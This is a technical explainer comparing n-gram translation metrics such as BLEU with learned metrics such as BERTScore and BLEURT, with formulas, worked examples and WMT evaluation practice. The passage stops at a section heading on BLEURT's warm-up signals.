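# BERTScore, BLEURT and NUBIA: learned metrics for generated text compared with n-gram metrics

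## Scoring text against a reference, and judging the scorers

BERTScore, BLEURT and NUBIA are automatic metrics that score text written by a program, such as a translation, summary or caption. Each compares that text, the candidate, with a reference, which a person has usually written for the same input. Older metrics, called n-gram metrics, count the words or characters that the two texts share. The best known is BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced for machine translation in 2002. BERTScore instead compares vectors that a neural network computes for the words. BLEURT and NUBIA also use neural networks, but their developers trained them on scores from human raters, so they predict the rating a person would give.

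Metrics exist because human rating is slow and expensive. Much of the research on them comes from machine translation, especially from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, where teams submit translation systems and metrics for comparison. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reports that WMT typically gathered 1,500 to 2,500 human ratings for each system in 2019. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports that professional translators took between 54 and 167 seconds to rate a passage, depending on the group of raters and the procedure. A team that wants to try fifty variants of a system can score them all with BLEU in an afternoon, but cannot afford to collect human ratings for each one.

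A reference-based metric takes a reference and a candidate and returns one number, by convention higher for a better candidate. Some metrics, such as COMET, also take the source text. A single reference shows only one of the many good ways to say something. BLEU's designers intended it for several references per input, but Mathur and colleagues note that in recent years researchers have used only one. People don't always write references from scratch. The references WMT (2026) announced for its 2026 evaluation are machine outputs that people have corrected or that an automatic procedure has selected and reviewed. The same announcement lists BLEU, chrF and BERTScore among the baselines, alongside large language models such as GPT-5.6 Terra, so the older metrics are still in use.

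### Counting shared n-grams

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens, and a token is the unit into which a program splits text. For the moment a token can stand for a word. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, write the two basic quantities in terms of the list $S_x^n$ of n-grams in the reference $x$ and the list $S_{\hat{x}}^n$ of n-grams in the candidate $\hat{x}$:

$$P_n = \frac{\sum_{w \in S_{\hat{x}}^n} \mathbb{I}[w \in S_x^n]}{|S_{\hat{x}}^n|}, \qquad R_n = \frac{\sum_{w \in S_x^n} \mathbb{I}[w \in S_{\hat{x}}^n]}{|S_x^n|}$$

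The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Precision, $P_n$, is therefore the share of the candidate's n-grams that occur in the reference. Recall, $R_n$, is the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the candidate.

BLEU starts from precision and repairs some of its faults. Under the formula above, the candidate "the the the the" has perfect unigram precision against any reference that contains "the". BLEU clips the counts: each n-gram in the reference can match only once, and the precision falls to 1/4 if the reference has a single "the". BLEU also pools its counts. It adds up the matches over the whole test set and divides by the number of n-grams in all the candidates together, which yields one precision for each length *n*, usually from 1 to 4. The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions times a brevity penalty:

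$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP} \cdot (P_1 P_2 P_3 P_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \mathrm{BP} = \min\left(1,\; e^{1 - r/c}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the total length of the candidates and $r$ is the total length of the references. The penalty is necessary because precision ignores omissions. For example, the one-word candidate "people" has perfect unigram precision against any reference that contains it. If the candidates total 90 words and the references 100, the penalty lowers the score by about a tenth.

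Three other n-gram metrics recur in the literature. ROUGE, common in summarisation research, measures recall. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 are $R_1$ and $R_2$, and ROUGE-L replaces the count of matches with the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

chrF compares runs of characters instead of words, up to six characters in the usual setting, and combines precision with recall, with more weight on recall. Two forms of one word, such as "translate" and "translated", count as different words for BLEU but share most of their character n-grams, which helps in languages with many word endings.

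METEOR compares single words but accepts looser matches where no exact one exists, so "running" can match "run" and a word can match its synonym. For this it relies on a stemmer, a synonym lexicon and a table of paraphrases. When Zhang and colleagues wrote, the full set was available for only five languages.

### A worked example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the weakness of exact matching with the reference "people like foreign cars". The candidate "consumers prefer imported cars" means nearly the same thing but shares only one word with the reference. Another candidate, "people like visiting places abroad", is about travel but shares two.

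| Length of n-gram | "people like visiting places abroad" | "consumers prefer imported cars" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 matches of 5 | 1 match of 4 |
| 2 | 1 match of 4 | 0 matches of 3 |
| 3 | 0 matches of 3 | 0 matches of 2 |
| 4 | 0 matches of 2 | 0 matches of 1 |

The travel sentence shares "people", "like" and the bigram "people like" with the reference. The good paraphrase shares only "cars". Neither candidate is shorter than the reference, so BLEU's brevity penalty is 1 for both. With unigrams and bigrams alone, the travel sentence scores $\sqrt{0.40 \times 0.25} \approx 0.32$ and the paraphrase scores $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0} = 0$. ROUGE-1 recall also favors the travel sentence, at 2/4 against 1/4 for the paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues report that METEOR wrongly ranks the travel sentence first too, even though it matches synonyms.

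With the usual four n-gram lengths, both candidates score exactly zero, because a geometric mean is zero if any factor is. This hardly matters on a test set of a thousand sentences, since some four-gram will match somewhere and BLEU pools the counts. But single sentences very often score zero, and a metric that returns zero for half the sentences cannot rank them. Sentence-level BLEU therefore needs smoothing, which replaces zero counts with a small positive number.

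SacreBLEU, a standard implementation of BLEU, offers several smoothing methods. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) used its exponential setting, which replaces the first zero count with 1/2, the next with 1/4 and the next with 1/8. The travel sentence then has precisions of 2/5, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/8 and a score of 0.21. The paraphrase has precisions of 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and 1/8 and a score of 0.16. Smoothing makes the two scores comparable, but the paraphrase still wrongly scores lower than the travel sentence.

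N-gram overlap can also stay high when a change in word order alters the meaning. In a sentence of the form "A because B", where A and B are five-word clauses with no words in common, swapping the clauses reverses cause and effect but preserves every word and eight of the ten bigrams. Using longer n-grams lowers the score more for the swap, but also for harmless rewording.

### Words as vectors

Neural metrics replace the yes-or-no match with a degree of similarity. The network first splits the text into tokens. BERT, the language model that BERTScore is named after, keeps common words whole and breaks unfamiliar ones into shorter pieces from its vocabulary. It then assigns each token an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers.

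These numbers come from training a network on large amounts of raw text. BERT's training hides some of the words and adjusts the network until it predicts them well. Words that can fill the same gaps tend to end up with similar vectors, so "foreign" and "imported" can have similar vectors even though their spellings have little in common.

Earlier methods stored one fixed vector per word. A contextual embedding also depends on the surrounding words, so "like" has a different vector in "people like foreign cars" than in "it looks like rain". BERT produces contextual embeddings by passing the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector with information from the other tokens in the text. The final vector for "cars" therefore partly reflects whether the sentence is about buying cars or crashing them.

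To compare two vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, these metrics commonly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\| \, \|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. In two dimensions, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are perpendicular and have a similarity of 0, while vectors pointing in opposite directions have a similarity of −1. Doubling a vector doesn't change the similarity, which depends only on direction. BERTScore is calculated from these similarities between the candidate's tokens and the reference's.

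### What human raters do

A metric is judged by comparing its scores with people's ratings, which WMT has collected under several schemes. The raters score segments, which were single sentences until 2024 and have been longer passages since.

Under direct assessment (DA), a rater sees a translation beside the source or the reference and rates it from 0 to 100 with a slider. Some raters are harsh and some use only the top of the scale, so the organisers standardise each rater's scores. They also discard the work of raters who fail built-in checks. A system's score is the mean score of its translations.

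In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), experts mark each erroneous stretch of text and record its category and severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. WMT (2025) deducted 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. A segment with one major error, two minor ones and a misplaced comma therefore gets −7.1. An untranslated segment gets a fixed −25, which oddly ranks it above a translation with six major errors, which gets −30.

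Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a compromise between the two. Raters mark major and minor errors without sorting them into categories, then set a slider from 0 to 100. The guidelines define 0 as "broken", 33 as "flawed", 66 as "good" and 100 as "perfect". In 2025, WMT used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for two. For 2026, it moved to contrastive ESA, in which the rater sees three systems' translations of the same document side by side.

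All of these ratings are noisy. In a small experiment on English–Japanese translation, Zouhar and colleagues found that two raters who scored the same translation under ESA differed by 15.9 points on average. When the same rater scored a translation twice, the two scores differed by 5.9 points. Clearer guidelines and a scale in steps of 5 reduced the gap between raters to 13.4 points. In a larger experiment with other raters and systems, the gap was 20.0 points when raters saw one translation at a time and 17.0 when they saw three, and the time per segment fell from 78 to 54 seconds. Even with these changes, a metric's score for a single passage is compared with a human rating that differs by more than ten points on average from one rater to another.

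### Measuring agreement

Given a human score and a metric score for each system, the traditional measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})(m_i - \bar{m})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - \bar{m})^2}}$$

Here $h_i$ and $m_i$ are the human and metric scores of system $i$, and the bars denote means. The coefficient is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and near 0 when there is no linear relation. Because it uses squared distances from the mean, one system far from the rest can dominate it. An invented example with four systems shows this.

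| System | Mean human rating | Mean metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 |
| B | 78 | 61 |
| C | 76 | 62 |
| D | 40 | 30 |

Pearson's *r* for these four systems is 0.99, but only because D is far worse than the others. Without D, the coefficient is −1, because the metric ranks the three good systems in exactly the wrong order. A developer choosing between A and B would do better to ignore this metric.

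Kendall's tau depends only on order. It is the number of pairs of systems that the metric and the raters order alike, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. The four systems make six pairs. The metric and the raters agree on the three pairs that include D and disagree on the other three, so tau is 0. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs ordered alike, here 3/6, or 0.5, which is no better than random guessing. Without ties, pairwise accuracy equals $(\tau + 1)/2$, so the two measures carry the same information. Mathur and colleagues argued for looking at pairs because researchers use metrics to decide which of two systems is better, so a metric should be judged by how often it gets that decision right.

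Pairwise accuracy has a bluntness of its own. A pair that raters can barely tell apart counts as much as a pair with an obvious winner. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, proposed soft pairwise accuracy to deal with this. For each pair of systems $i$ and $j$ they compute two p-values, one from the human ratings and one from the metric's scores, and average the closeness of the two over all $N(N-1)/2$ pairs:

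$$\mathrm{SPA} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - |p_{ij}^h - p_{ij}^m|\right)$$

The p-values come from a permutation test. Each of 1,000 shuffles randomly swaps the two systems' scores on some sentences, leaves the rest alone, and then recomputes the difference between the systems' averages. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which this difference is at least as large as the real one. If system $i$ leads by 10 points and only 1% of the shuffles produce a lead that large, $p$ is 0.01, and the lead is very unlikely to be luck. If $i$ trails by 10 points, $p$ may be 0.99. Two systems with equal averages get a value of about 0.5.

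Suppose that in the toy set the human p-values are 0.25 for A against B, 0.25 for B against C and 0.10 for A against C, while the metric's are 0.65, 0.65 and 0.80. Those pairs contribute 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The three pairs with D contribute 1 each, because the human and metric scores both separate D decisively from the others, in the same order. Soft pairwise accuracy is then 4.5/6, or 0.75. The metric still orders three pairs wrongly, but its scores separate them only weakly, and the raters also found them close. If its scores had separated A, B and C decisively in the wrong order, with p-values near 1, the result would have been 0.60.

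Soft pairwise accuracy also separates metrics better than pairwise accuracy does. Fourteen systems form 91 pairs, so pairwise accuracy can take only 92 values. On the 2022 English–German data, Thompson and colleagues found that 21 metrics had only 11 distinct scores among them under pairwise accuracy, but 21 under soft pairwise accuracy. The soft measure also raised the number of statistically significant differences between metrics by an average of 31% over six data sets. The choice of measure matters less for the ranking. When Lavie and colleagues computed both on the 2025 data, the scores and the order of the metrics were very similar, though soft pairwise accuracy sorted the metrics into 20 significance groups and pairwise accuracy into 10.

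WMT's practice has followed these arguments. Its organisers first used Spearman's rank correlation, then replaced it with Pearson's *r* in 2014 because Spearman's harshly penalised swaps between systems with almost equal scores. They adopted pairwise accuracy in 2021 and the soft version in 2024, and used Pearson's *r* and Kendall's tau as secondary measures in 2025. For single segments, WMT uses another variant of pairwise accuracy, which compares translations of the same source segment and gives a metric credit for a tie when raters also scored the two translations equally. Continuous metric scores almost never tie exactly, so the procedure first sets how small a difference counts as a tie for each metric.

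### System level and segment level

System-level evaluation measures how well a metric ranks whole systems, while segment-level evaluation measures how well it ranks individual translations. A metric can do well at the system level and badly at the segment level, mainly because averaging over many segments cancels out much of the random error in individual scores.

A metric that is unreliable on single sentences can still compare systems reliably, because averaging over many sentences reduces random error. Suppose that every translation by system X deserves 2 points more than system Y's translation of the same sentence, and that the metric's scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. On a single sentence, the error in the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 21 points, so the metric ranks the better translation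 first only about 54% of the time. When the scores are averaged over 1,000 sentences, that standard deviation falls to about 0.7 points, and the metric ranks X first 99.9% of the time.

Averaging removes only random error. If the metric overrates Y by 3 points on every sentence because Y's wording is closer to the references, scoring more sentences only makes the wrong answer more certain. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, separated bias from random error by repeatedly resampling WMT data from 2016 to 2019, with 1,324 pairs of systems translating into English. BERTScore disagreed with the human ordering on 10.2% of pairs. Bias accounted for 8.6 percentage points of that, the metric's random variation for 1.3, and noise in the human labels for 0.3. At the system level, averaging had already removed most of the random error.

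For human raters, Wei and Jia assume the reverse, no bias but high variance. They define the right answer as the average over infinitely many ratings, so an average over enough ratings converges on it, but an average over a few can easily miss it. They cite a case from WMT 2020 in which the human evaluation of two translation systems contradicted most of the metrics, but a second round of manual evaluation agreed with them.

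This noise affects segment-level results most, because each translation may have only one or two ratings. Even a metric that matched the average opinion of a thousand raters would often disagree with a single rater. Noisy ratings therefore explain part of the low segment-level agreement. They can't explain all of it, because all metrics are compared with the same ratings, yet their order differs between the two levels. In WMT's 2025 results, Lavie and colleagues report that the large language model GPT-4.1, prompted to act as a judge, was in the top group at system level and in the eighteenth group at segment level. Its scores were 0.849 and 0.489 respectively, but these come from different measures, so only the ranks can be compared.

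## How BERTScore works

Like n-gram metrics, BERTScore computes precision and recall over single words, but it replaces exact matching with cosine similarity. Zhang and colleagues took contextual embeddings from existing language models and used a fixed formula to compare them, without training a new network.

### From two sentences to a score

The chosen language model's tokenizer first splits the reference and the candidate into tokens. The model then processes each sentence separately and assigns every token a contextual embedding. BERTScore scales these vectors to length 1, so the cosine similarity of two tokens is the dot product of their vectors. Computing it for every pair gives a matrix with one row for each reference token and one column for each candidate token.

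Next, the program matches each token with the most similar token in the other sentence. This matching is greedy: each token takes its best match regardless of what the other tokens match. Recall is the average similarity of the matches for the reference tokens, precision is the same average for the candidate tokens, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$R = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j} S_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i} S_{ij}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

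Here $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the $i$th reference token and the $j$th candidate token, and $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of tokens in the reference and the candidate. If the similarity were 1 for identical words and 0 for different words, these formulas would give the unigram recall $R_1$ and precision $P_1$ of the n-gram metrics.

The matrix below compares "people like foreign cars" with the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars". The similarities are invented for illustration, and each word counts as one token.

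| Reference token | consumers | prefer | imported | cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | **0.72** | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| like | 0.38 | **0.76** | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| foreign | 0.37 | 0.34 | **0.80** | 0.48 |
| cars | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.55 | **0.94** |

The highest values in the rows are 0.72, 0.76, 0.80 and 0.94, so recall is 3.22/4, or 0.805. The highest values in the columns are the same, so precision and F1 are also 0.805. ROUGE-1 recall for this candidate was only 1/4, because the first three pairs did not count as matches. The two occurrences of "cars" have a similarity below 1 because their contexts differ.

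Precision and recall differ when one sentence contains something that the other lacks. Suppose the candidate ends with an extra word, "today", whose best match in the reference has a similarity of 0.40. Precision falls to 3.62/5, or 0.72, while recall stays at 0.805 and F1 is 0.76. If the candidate instead leaves out "imported", the best remaining match for "foreign" is "cars", at 0.48, so recall falls to 0.73 and precision barely changes. In practice every value would shift a little, because adding or removing a word changes the context of all the others. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 for machine translation because neither precision nor recall was consistently better in their tests.

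When there are several references, the program scores the candidate against each one and keeps the highest score. The network makes BERTScore slower than BLEU, but not by much. On a single graphics card, Zhang and colleagues scored a test set of 2,998 sentences in 15.6 seconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for SacreBLEU.

### Weighting rare words

In the formulas above, a match for "the" counts as much as a match for "foreign". An optional setting gives rarer words more weight through their inverse document frequency, or idf. For a test set with $M$ references, the idf of a token $w$ is

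$$\mathrm{idf}(w) = -\log \left( \frac{\text{number of references that contain } w}{M} \right)$$

and weighted recall becomes

$$R_{\mathrm{idf}} = \frac{\sum_{i} g_i \, \max_{j} S_{ij}}{\sum_{i} g_i}$$

where $g_i$ is the idf of the $i$th reference token. Precision changes in the same way. A token that occurs in every reference, as a full stop nearly does, has a weight close to zero. Candidates may contain tokens that no reference contains, so the program adds one to the counts to keep the logarithm finite.

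Suppose that, out of 1,000 references, "people" occurs in 50, "like" in 100, and "foreign" and "cars" in 10 each. With natural logarithms, their weights are 3.0, 2.3, 4.6 and 4.6. These weights raise recall in the worked example from 0.805 to 0.82, because the two rarest words have the best matches.

Because the weights come from the references, they are the same for every system on a given test set. They change from one test set to another, so the same pair of sentences can get different scores. With only ten references, a common word that happens to occur in just one of them gets as much weight as a rare technical term. Zhang and colleagues warn on the page for their software package, bert-score, that idf becomes unreliable when there are few references. In their translation experiments the weighting helped slightly or not at all, and the package leaves it off by default.

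### Choosing the model and the layer

BERTScore is a family of metrics, because its formula works with any model that produces contextual embeddings. Zhang and colleagues tested twelve models in the paper, and the package now supports about 130. Its default for English is RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer successor to BERT with an improved training procedure. It uses separate BERT models for Chinese and Turkish, and a multilingual BERT that covers 104 languages for most others. For English, the developers now recommend a version of DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, over the default because its scores agree better with human ratings on WMT's 2016 data.

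The user must also choose a layer, because the model computes a different vector for each token at every layer. Zhang and colleagues calculated BERTScore from each layer and kept the one whose scores correlated best with human ratings of individual translations into English from WMT 2016. For the Chinese model, they used English–Chinese ratings from 2017. Middle or upper-middle layers usually worked best, and the correlation dropped markedly in the last few. The chosen layer is the 17th of 24 for RoBERTa-large, the 9th of 12 for the English BERT-base and the 7th of 24 for XLNet-large.

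Zhang and colleagues used human ratings from 2016 to choose which layer of the network BERTScore uses, but not to adjust the network's parameters. The 2016 data are therefore unsuitable as an independent test of BERTScore. Zhang and colleagues also chose the multilingual model's layer using English text, although most people use that model for other languages.

### Greedy and optimal matching

Greedy matching lets several tokens match the same token. Suppose the candidate is "cars cars cars cars" and each copy has the similarities in the last column of the matrix. Every copy matches the reference's "cars", so precision is 0.94. BLEU clips its counts to avoid this problem. BERTScore has no clipping and relies on recall to penalize such repetition. Recall is only 0.56 here because "people", "like" and "foreign" have no good match, but F1 is still 0.70, not far below the 0.805 of the good paraphrase.

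An optimal matching considers all the tokens together. Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019), in *MoverScore*, introduced a metric of this kind at about the same time as BERTScore. It treats each sentence as a set of weights, one for each token, that add up to 1. The program then finds the cheapest way to move the candidate's weights onto the reference's tokens:

$$\min_{T \geq 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij} \, C_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j T_{ij} = w_i, \quad \sum_i T_{ij} = v_j$$

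$T_{ij}$ is the amount of weight that moves from candidate token $i$ to reference token $j$, and $C_{ij}$ is the distance between their embeddings. The weights $w_i$ and $v_j$ come from idf. The constraints require every reference token to receive its full share, so with equal weights only a quarter of the weight on the repeated "cars" could move to "cars" in the reference. The rest would have to move to the three unrelated words, and the average similarity would be 0.56. A token can also divide its weight among several others, which helps when a single word corresponds to a phrase.

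In practice the choice of matching makes little difference. When Zhao and colleagues gave both metrics the same BERT layer, their correlations with human ratings differed by at most 0.005 on four language pairs. They suggest contextual embeddings soften the greedy matching, because each vector already contains information about the whole sentence. In a similar comparison by Zhang and colleagues on seven language pairs, greedy F1 beat the single-word version of MoverScore's distance on all seven under basic settings, and on five when both methods had MoverScore's other features.

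Those other features account for most of MoverScore's advantage in its original paper. MoverScore combines the last five layers of BERT instead of using one, and its BERT has had extra training on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first implies the second. In *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022) found that BERTScore and MoverScore had the same average correlation of 0.718 on the 2017 data when both used ordinary BERT. Switching MoverScore to the MNLI version raised its correlation to 0.737. The three researchers, including Eger, who helped develop MoverScore, doubt that its more complicated matching matters much.

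YiSi-1, by Lo (2019), in *YiSi*, is closer still to BERTScore. It too takes cosine similarities between tokens and picks the best match for each. It first appeared in 2018 with fixed word vectors, and Lo replaced them with BERT embeddings the next year, choosing the layers from Zhang and colleagues' results. YiSi-1 always applies idf weights and can compare short runs of tokens as well as single ones. An optional extra compares who did what to whom, as identified by a grammatical parser. Its final score also favors recall:

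$$\text{YiSi-1} = \frac{PR}{\alpha P + (1 - \alpha) R}, \qquad \alpha = 0.7$$

When α is 0.5, this is the ordinary F1. The candidate with the superfluous "today" had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.805, and the formula gives it 0.78 instead of its F1 of 0.76. An addition therefore lowers the score less than it does under BERTScore, and an omission lowers it more.

### Why raw scores crowd together

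Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but BERTScores occupy a small part of that range. With RoBERTa-large, they often fall between 0.85 and 0.95, according to *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines* (Zhang, Kishore and Wu), a note that accompanies the package. A score of 0.90 looks excellent, but the translation may be mediocre.

The likely cause is that language models' vectors tend to point in similar directions. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reports that the vectors lie in a narrow cone in almost every layer of BERT and two other models. If they pointed evenly in all directions, two random words would have an average similarity of 0. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

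*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) attributes this to between one and five entries in each vector that are large enough to dominate the calculation. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or about 0.99. Without the first entry, they are perpendicular and their similarity is 0. In many cases, removing a single entry from real embeddings completely changed which pairs of tokens were similar. The paper recommends standardising the entries before comparing vectors. BERTScore instead scales each vector to length 1, which doesn't change the relative size of its entries.

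Greedy matching raises the scores further because it keeps only the highest value in each row or column. Even unrelated sentences usually share a full stop and a few common words, and these match well.

### Rescaling with a baseline

To spread the scores out, Zhang and colleagues measure how high BERTScore is for sentences that have nothing to do with each other. They pair sentences at random from a large collection of web text and call the average score the baseline, $b$. The paper gives the number of pairs as a million, while the note describes a million sentences grouped into half a million pairs. The rescaled score is

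$$\hat{s} = \frac{s - b}{1 - b}$$

A score equal to the random average becomes 0, and a perfect 1 stays at 1. A candidate gets a negative score if it matches its reference worse than a random sentence would.

With an illustrative baseline of 0.85, two systems with raw scores of 0.92 and 0.93 have rescaled scores of 0.07/0.15 and 0.08/0.15, or about 0.47 and 0.53. The gap grows from 0.01 to about 0.067, which looks far more impressive. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the systems, Pearson's *r* or Kendall's tau, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same positive number.

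Rescaling does not strengthen the evidence that one system is better, because it multiplies random variation by the same factor as the gap between the systems. If the raw difference of 0.01 has a standard error of 0.005, the rescaled difference of 0.067 has a standard error of 0.033, and both differences are two standard errors from zero. In a permutation test, every shuffled difference grows by the same factor too, so the p-value is identical. Rescaling also cannot determine how large a difference must be before people notice it.

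The baseline $b$ depends on the language, model and layer, and precision, recall and F1 each have their own. It can vary a great deal, as the paper's raw and rescaled scores for several translation systems show. For translations into German, scored with multilingual BERT, a raw F1 of 0.867 becomes 0.656 after rescaling, which implies a baseline of about 0.61. For translations into English, 0.943 becomes 0.664, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. With that higher baseline, the German system's rescaled score would have been about 0.2. A raw BERTScore is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model produced it.

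### What to report with a score

The package prints a short code with every result so that others can repeat the calculation. For example, a code that begins with `roberta-large_L17_no-idf` stands for layer 17 of RoBERTa-large without idf weighting. The rest gives the versions of bert-score and the library that runs the language model, and it ends in "rescaled" if the program has applied the baseline. A paper should also say whether its figure is precision, recall or F1 and, if it uses idf weighting, identify the set of references.

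Software versions matter because small changes in tokenization alter the scores. The package offers a faster tokenizer that gives slightly different results from the standard one, and RoBERTa's tokenizer turns repeated spaces into extra tokens. Different packages also have different defaults. gec-metrics' *gec_metrics.metrics.bertscore module* uses the basic English BERT with rescaling on, while modern-bert-score's *Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score* uses a newer model, ModernBERT-base, with rescaling off. Running all three packages on the same file with default settings gives three BERTScores that are not comparable.

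The original paper shows why the code is useful. Its text attributes the scores for German–English translation to an English BERT model, but the code in the footnote names layer 17 of RoBERTa-large. The reported baseline of 0.83 supports the footnote, because the package's own example with RoBERTa-large, which rescales an F1 of 0.9593 to 0.7590, implies the same baseline.

When Chen and colleagues repeated the BERTScore experiments on WMT's 2018 data, most of their correlations came within about 0.001 of the published ones, and none was off by more than about 0.003. MoverScore was harder to reproduce. They matched five of its seven published results for 2017 exactly, but got lower results for Finnish and Latvian. MoverScore's developers explained privately that they had prepared the text differently for those two languages, which was not apparent from the paper or the code.

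### What the formula leaves out

BERTScore's formula ignores word order. It matches each token with the most similar token anywhere in the other sentence, so shuffling the rows or columns of the similarity matrix doesn't change the score. With one fixed vector per word, "A because B" and "B because A" would get a perfect score of 1. Any penalty for the swap must come from the embeddings, which differ between the two sentences because the tokens' neighbors and positions differ. The size of that penalty depends on the model, and researchers have measured it with altered sentences.

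The formula also doesn't account for how serious an error is. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens, of which 19 match at 0.98 and one matches at 0.85. The average is only 0.0065 lower than if all 20 had matched at 0.98, whether the weaker match is a harmless synonym or a wrong name. Wrong words can easily have high similarities to the right ones. For example, "Monday" and "Tuesday" fit almost all the same contexts, so their vectors tend to be close. Idf weighting increases the penalty for a mismatch on a rare word, even if that word is a harmless synonym.

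Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 German–English translations by human rating and by BERTScore, and found cases where the two rankings differed widely. One translation had "English" instead of "German" in a sentence about people kept out of the job market by a lack of German. Human raters ranked it 558th, but BERTScore ranked it 131st. BERTScore underrated another translation, which gave a man's height as "1,80 metres" where the reference had "5ft 11in". The raters ranked it 124th and BERTScore ranked it 551st, since recognising the heights as equal requires a unit conversion, which comparing single tokens cannot do.

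BERT and RoBERTa accept at most 510 tokens of text, and the BERTScore package cuts off the rest. An error after that point in the candidate has no effect on the score.

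## How BLEURT works

BERTScore's fixed formula contains no information about which differences matter to readers. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), researchers at Google, added that information in *BLEURT* by training a network on human ratings. The name stands for Bilingual Evaluation Understudy with Representations from Transformers. The first three words come from BLEU, and BERT is a transformer, a type of network.

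### One network for both sentences

BERTScore passes the reference and the candidate through BERT separately. BLEURT joins them into a single input, so every token's vector can draw on both sentences from the first layer onward. The input begins with a special token that stands for no word, and its vector in the last layer serves as a summary of the whole pair. One linear layer turns this summary vector $\mathbf{v}$ into the score:

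$$\hat{y} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{v} + b$$

In the larger version of BLEURT, which uses a 24-layer BERT, $\mathbf{v}$ has 1,024 entries. $\mathbf{W}$ holds one weight for each of them and $b$ is a constant, so the score is a weighted sum plus a constant. Training adjusts $\mathbf{W}$, $b$ and all of BERT's own parameters to reduce the average squared error over $N$ rated pairs:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2$$

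Here $y_i$ is the human rating. If the rating is 0.5, a prediction of 0.2 adds 0.09 to the sum and a prediction of −0.5 adds 1.0, so large errors dominate.

BLEURT does not match tokens or compute precision and recall. If raters score a candidate much lower for saying "English" instead of "German", BLEURT can learn to do the same, which an average of cosine similarities cannot. BERTScore's similarity matrix shows which tokens lowered a score, but BLEURT has no equivalent. BLEURT's equation also does not guarantee that a sentence compared with itself scores exactly 1, or that the score stays the same when the reference and candidate are swapped. BERTScore's F1 guarantees both when idf weighting is not used.

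### Three stages of training

A network this flexible needs many examples, and human ratings are scarce. In 2020 the largest public collection, from WMT, held about 260,000 ratings, all of news text (Sellam and Parikh, 2020, *Evaluating Natural Language Generation with BLEURT*). A metric trained only on these may do badly on other subjects, a problem known as domain shift. Quality drift is another risk, since a metric trained on ratings of weak systems from 2015 may fail to distinguish between the best systems of 2019. Sellam and colleagues therefore added an extra training stage between BERT's original training and training on the human ratings.

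| Stage | Training data | What the network predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | Raw text | Hidden words |
| Warm-up | About 6.5 million altered Wikipedia sentences | Nine automatic signals |
| Fine-tuning | Human ratings of translations | The rating |

BLEURT's first stage used the public version of BERT. The warm-up ran for 800,000 steps of 32 sentence pairs each, or about four passes through the altered sentences, though most of the benefit came in the first two. Fine-tuning took 40,000 steps. For the tests on WMT data, BLEURT was trained on ratings from earlier years, which provided only 5,360 records for the 2017 test but 147,691 for the 2019 test.

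### Altering Wikipedia sentences

The warm-up needs pairs that resemble a reference and an imperfect candidate. Sellam and colleagues worried that existing collections of related sentences would lack the typical faults of text generators, such as omissions, repetitions and nonsensical substitutions, so they made their own pairs by altering 1.8 million segments of Wikipedia in three ways.

Mask filling hides up to 15 tokens, either scattered through the sentence or in one consecutive run, and has BERT fill the gaps. The result is usually fluent but may differ in meaning from the original sentence. The program looks for a likely combination of words across the gaps, because filling each gap independently would tend to produce strings of commas.

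Back-translation uses a translation model to turn the sentence into another language and back into English. Most results are paraphrases, and the rest contain the kinds of mistakes that translation systems make.

Word dropping deletes random words from about 30% of the sentences that the other two methods produced. It can delete any number of words, up to the whole sentence. These examples prepare the metric for the truncated or empty text that real systems sometimes return.

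### Nine signals for each pair

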